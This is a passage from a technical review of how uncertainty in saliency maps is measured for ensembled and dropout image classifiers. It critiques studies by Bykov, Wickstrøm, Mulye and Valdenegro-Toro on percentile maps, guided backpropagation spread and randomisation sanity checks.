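Other researchers set out to explain the prediction's uncertainty. *Gradient Based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) looks for the flaws in an image that make the prediction uncertain, and argues that ordinary gradient maps are unreliable for this purpose. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) separates regions where evidence is missing from regions where it conflicts.

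### Percentile maps and clusters

A mean map can hide that the networks fall into groups. If half the draws are network A, with map (2, 0) at the image (1, 1), and half are network B, with map (0, 2) at the same image, the mean map is (1, 1), which matches neither network's map.

Bykov and colleagues therefore also computed percentiles for each pixel. In their "intersection" map, a pixel's score is the 5th percentile of its attributions, so a positive score means at least 95% of the networks gave the pixel a positive attribution. The "union" map uses the 95th percentile, so a pixel scores high if even a small share of the networks gave it a high attribution. For A and B, the intersection is (0, 0) and the union is (2, 2). The intersection is empty although every network relied on one of the pixels, and the union adds up to 4 although the logit is 2. Percentile maps summarize many networks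 and do not satisfy completeness for any of them.

To test how well the maps highlight an object, Bykov and colleagues pasted MNIST digits onto random photographs and drew 100 maps for each of 10,000 images. They used layer-wise relevance propagation for this test, not integrated gradients. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random pixel of the digit scores higher than a random pixel of the background. The share is the fraction of positive attribution that falls on the digit, and a random map would have a share of 0.25.

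| Map | AUC: ensemble | Laplace | Dropout | Share: ensemble | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with mean weights | – | 0.535 | 0.535 | – | 0.846 | 0.918 |
| Mean map | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.512 | 0.936 | 0.851 | 0.914 |
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 0.156 | 0.149 | 0.170 | 1.000 | 0.783 | 0.988 |
| Union (95th percentile) | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.700 | 0.870 |

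Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union covers the object best, and that whatever the intersection marks as positive is very likely to lie on the object. The second conclusion holds for the ensemble and dropout, but not for the Laplace approximation, where the intersection had a lower share than the mean map. Its share also had a standard deviation of 0.41 between images, about what would result if 78% of the images scored 1 and the rest scored 0, perhaps because those images had no pixel that was positive in 95% of the draws.

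The AUC figures have a simpler explanation than better coverage, which is that attributions may vary more between networks on the digit than on the background. The intersection's AUC is far below 0.5, and the two AUCs add up to almost exactly 1, as one would expect in that case. Suppose that all attributions are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on the digit and 0.1 on the background. The 95th percentile is then 1.64 on the digit and 0.16 on the background, and the 5th percentile is −1.64 and −0.16. The union ranks the digit first and the intersection ranks it last, although no pixel has a consistent effect on the output. A high score in the union may therefore reflect attributions whose sign differs from one network to another.

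On microscope images of lung tissue, the differences were smaller. Bykov and colleagues trained a network with dropout that detected cancer with 87% accuracy, and compared its maps with cells that pathologists had marked. The AUC was 0.653 for the network with mean weights, 0.664 for the mean map, 0.596 for the 1st percentile and 0.720 for the 99th. The AUC's standard deviation across images was about 0.17. They suggest using high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the main danger, and low ones to find the areas most likely to be cancerous.

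A low-percentile map can also confirm that networks use a shortcut. In one collection of photographs, many pictures of horses carry a watermark, and earlier work had found that networks use it to recognise horses. Bykov and colleagues found the watermark in the 5th percentile map, so it counted as evidence for "horse" in at least 95% of their draws and is unlikely to be an accident of one draw.

Percentiles are computed for each pixel separately, so they cannot show which pixels are highlighted together. To find this out, Bykov and colleagues clustered the maps by linking each one to its nearest neighbours and looking for groups with few links between them. For one picture of trousers and a small network with dropout, the plain gradient maps formed seven clusters that emphasised different parts of the trousers. Bykov and colleagues interpret each cluster as a prediction strategy and its size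 as the strategy's importance. Establishing this would require a further test, such as covering the region that one cluster marks and checking whether the output changes mainly for the networks in that cluster.

Percentiles and clusters are not guaranteed to capture the map from the best possible model. *But Are You Sure?* constructs sets of explanations that contain that model's explanation with high probability, even though the model is unknown.

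### Guided backpropagation on colon polyps

Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen were the first to combine guided backpropagation with dropout sampling, in work on segmenting polyps, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation* (2018) used dropout to measure the uncertainty of the predictions and computed guided maps separately. *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation* (2020) combined the two under the name Monte Carlo guided backpropagation.

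Their network, FCN-8, labels each pixel of a colonoscopy image as polyp or background. They ran it ten times on the same image with a dropout rate of one half, computed a guided backpropagation map each time, and then calculated the standard deviation of each pixel's value across the ten maps.

In two examples where the network outlined the polyp correctly, the guided map marked both the polyp and an area near the left edge of the image. The attributions varied little on the polyp and a lot near the edge. Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that the network was certain that the polyp was important but uncertain whether the other area was. In a third example, the network wrongly marked a large part of the colon wall as a polyp. The guided map marked large areas, but none had a low spread, and Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that this would warn a doctor not to trust the result.

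These are individual images, and the study has no measurement over the whole test set of whether the spread of the maps separates correct predictions from wrong ones. (For the spread of the predictions it does, and precision fell as they included more uncertain pixels.)

The spread also leaves out uncertainty about the encoder, because FCN-8 applies dropout only in the first part of the decoder, which turns the extracted features back into a full-sized picture. All ten model samples therefore shared the same encoder, including the early filters that guided maps depend on most. However uncertain those filters were, the maps could hardly have differed much in the edges they marked.

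### Eight combinations compared

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) made the most direct comparison of the two saliency methods in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*. They combined both methods with each of deep ensembles, dropout, DropConnect and Flipout, and tested the eight combinations on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a set of face photographs labelled by expression. They used a small convolutional network with three blocks and two fully connected layers.

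For each image, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro computed the mean map, the standard deviation map, and the coefficient of variation, which is a pixel's standard deviation divided by its mean. In pictures of a truck and of a surprised face, guided backpropagation had high means and low standard deviations on the relevant parts, while the integrated gradients maps were scattered and varied more. The researchers conclude that guided backpropagation produces "useful and highly confident" results with any of the four sampling methods. They again reported low uncertainty when they published the study at a computer vision workshop in 2025.

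They judged the spread by eye from example heatmaps and did not average it over the images. Standard deviations are also hard to compare between the two methods, whose attributions have different units. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 shrinks guided backpropagation attributions by a factor of 255 but leaves integrated gradients attributions unchanged. The coefficient of variation avoids this problem but has others.

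To check the quality of the maps, they computed insertion and deletion scores, removing or adding pixels in the order of the mean map. For insertion they started from a noisy image. They list the scores by class, and averaging over the classes gives these figures:

| Images | Sampling method | Insertion (higher is better): integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Deletion (lower is better): integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
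|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.547 | 0.537 | 0.606 | 0.554 |
| | Dropout | 0.582 | 0.551 | 0.368 | 0.320 |
| | DropConnect | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.365 | 0.310 |
| | Flipout | 0.598 | 0.586 | 0.334 | 0.301 |
| FER+ | Ensemble | 0.343 | 0.296 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| | Dropout | 0.421 | 0.399 | 0.311 | 0.293 |
| | DropConnect | 0.305 | 0.209 | 0.239 | 0.256 |
| | Flipout | 0.369 | 0.328 | 0.308 | 0.271 |

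Integrated gradients had the better insertion score in all eight rows, and guided backpropagation had the better deletion score in seven. Guided backpropagation had the lower spread, but it was not more faithful overall, at least by these scores. Most of the differences are small, and there is no random pixel order for comparison.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also removed pixels in order of their standard deviation. With ensembles on CIFAR-10, this gave deletion scores of 0.571 for integrated gradients and 0.540 for guided backpropagation, slightly better than the scores from the mean maps. So the pixels on which the networks disagreed most were at least as influential as those with the highest mean. A high standard deviation often just means that the attributions are large, so it is not evidence that the pixel is unimportant.

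Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also computed the FER+ maps for the true expression instead of the predicted one. The integrated gradients maps changed slightly and the guided backpropagation maps even less. The researchers suggest that the changes were small because most of the sampled predictions were correct, in which case the two versions are the same. That would apply to both methods equally, but the weak dependence of guided maps on the class, noted earlier, would also explain why they changed less.

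### Why low spread is weak evidence

The networks ReLU(x) and −0.5 ReLU(x) disagree about the most basic question, whether the pixel raises or lowers the output. At x = 1 with a baseline of 0, the two methods report this disagreement very differently:

| | First network | Second network | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
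| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Guided backpropagation has a lower standard deviation and a higher mean, as in Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's heatmaps. It looks three times as certain because it replaced the second network's −0.5 with 0, though the networks agree no more than before.

The effect is stronger when the disagreement is complete. If a backward signal is normally distributed around zero, its mean is zero and its coefficient of variation is infinite. The guided rule sets the negative values to zero, which makes the mean positive and reduces the coefficient to 1.46.

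Summing over many neurons reduces the relative variation further. In the random one-layer network that Nie and colleagues analysed, every filter adds a non-negative amount in the direction of the image patch, and the standard deviation of that amount is about three times its mean. With N filters, the strength of the copied patch has a coefficient of variation of about 3/√N, which is 19% for 256 filters and 9% for 1,024. The strength of each copied patch would therefore vary fairly little across an ensemble of such networks, even though none of them had learned anything. For the plain gradient, the mean strength is zero, so the coefficient is infinite.

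The coefficient of variation makes the problem worse because it divides by the mean. Suppose two networks give guided attributions of 10.5 and 9.5, and 10 of each comes from the image and would be the same for any network. The coefficient is 0.05. Subtracting the shared part leaves 0.5 and −0.5, whose mean is zero, so the coefficient becomes infinite. Adding a copy of the image to every map can therefore lower a saliency method's coefficient.

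The coefficient is unstable where the mean is close to zero. Attributions of 1 and −0.9 give 19, while 1 and −1 give infinity, although the two pairs are nearly the same. The coefficient is negative wherever the mean is negative, and it is undefined for black pixels in an integrated gradients map with a black baseline, since both the mean and the standard deviation are zero. Both papers by Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also omit the square root from their formula for the standard deviation, so the formula defines the variance. Software that followed it literally would return a ratio that grows tenfold when all the attributions grow tenfold.

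Guided backpropagation's low spread may not be entirely an artefact, since some of the agreement may come from early filters that all the networks share. But the spread would be just as low if the networks disagreed about signs, so a separate test is needed to show that it depends on what the networks have learned.

### Randomising the network and measuring the spread

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) proposed such a test by adapting the two randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye reason that destroying what a network has learned should make its maps less certain, so the spread should rise as one randomises more weights and be higher for a network trained on shuffled labels.

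On CIFAR-10, they tested both saliency methods with dropout at a rate of one half. But instead of checking whether the spread rose, they measured how similar the maps were before and after randomisation, by SSIM. In the weight test, the similarity of the mean guided map fell to about 0.1, and the similarity of the standard deviation map fell less. For the label test, the SSIM figures were:

| | Mean map | Standard deviation map |
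|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.252 | 0.510 |

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that both methods pass both tests. By these figures, guided backpropagation was the more sensitive method, which seems to conflict with the earlier findings.

A lower SSIM shows that a map changed, but not in which direction. In their example image for the weight test, the integrated gradients maps of both the mean and the standard deviation became almost blank as they randomised more layers. This suggests that the spread fell, when the test was supposed to find that it rose.

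With dropout, the spread of the attributions should fall when randomisation makes the weights smaller. Suppose the logit is wx, and dropout removes the pixel's contribution half the time and doubles it otherwise. At x = 1, the attribution is 0 or 2w, with a mean of w and a standard deviation equal to the size of w. If randomisation replaces a trained weight of 2 with a random one of 0.05, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.05, while the coefficient of variation is 1 in both cases. Neither measure can be used to tell that the second network has learned nothing.

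The high 0.894 for integrated gradients probably comes from the multiplier. The standard deviation of a pixel's attribution is the pixel's distance from the baseline times the standard deviation of its average gradient. If the gradients vary by roughly the same amount everywhere, the standard deviation map mainly shows how far each pixel is from the baseline, whatever labels the network learned. In the mean map, positive and negative attributions partly cancel, so these distances are less visible.

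Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye did measure the spread directly on a table of Californian house prices, using a small fully connected network. Here the results were mixed:

| Sampling method | Guided backpropagation: weight test | Label test | LIME: weight test | Label test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| DropConnect | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Flipout | fail | fail | fail | pass |
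| Ensemble | pass | pass | pass | pass |

With Flipout, the spread even fell steadily as more layers were randomised. The ensemble was the only sampling method that passed every test. This may be because its members have different weights in every layer, but it is hard to tell from one small network with eight inputs.

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye state in their abstract that ensembles pass both tests with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and LIME, and they kept this claim in the version published at a 2024 workshop. Their table of results has no entry for ensembles with integrated gradients. They tested integrated gradients only on CIFAR-10, where they used only dropout, and they tested ensembles only on the house prices. So they also didn't test an ensemble with guided backpropagation on images, which is the combination shown in the example at the start of their paper.

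### Does the order of randomisation resolve the conflict?

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye randomised the network from the input upwards, while Adebayo and colleagues mainly went from the output downwards. Hedström and colleagues list this order among the known weaknesses of the weight test. Guided maps depend mostly on the early filters. Starting at the input destroys these filters in the first few steps, while starting at the output leaves them intact until the end. The two sets of results for intermediate stages are therefore compatible, and the newer set gives no reason to think that guided maps depend on the later layers.

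The order can't explain a difference between completely random networks, since both procedures end with one. In the X-ray example of Adebayo and colleagues, the guided maps of a trained and a fully random network looked the same, while in Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's example the guided maps turned into noise. Network size is a likely reason, because Nie and colleagues found that a random network needs many filters to reproduce the image and that a small one returns noise. The measure matters too, because Arun and colleagues also found low SSIM between the guided maps of trained and fully random networks.

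The label test does not randomise layers in order, but it also changes the early filters, because training on shuffled labels affects the whole network. Adebayo and colleagues had also seen guided maps change visibly in that test. Whether guided backpropagation's spread rises when only the later layers are random remains untested. A suitable experiment would take a deep ensemble of image classifiers, randomise each member's weights independently from the output layer down, and measure the spread at each stage. If the guided maps still agreed after randomisation had removed everything the members had learned about the classes, their agreement beforehand could not count as confidence in the explanation of a class.
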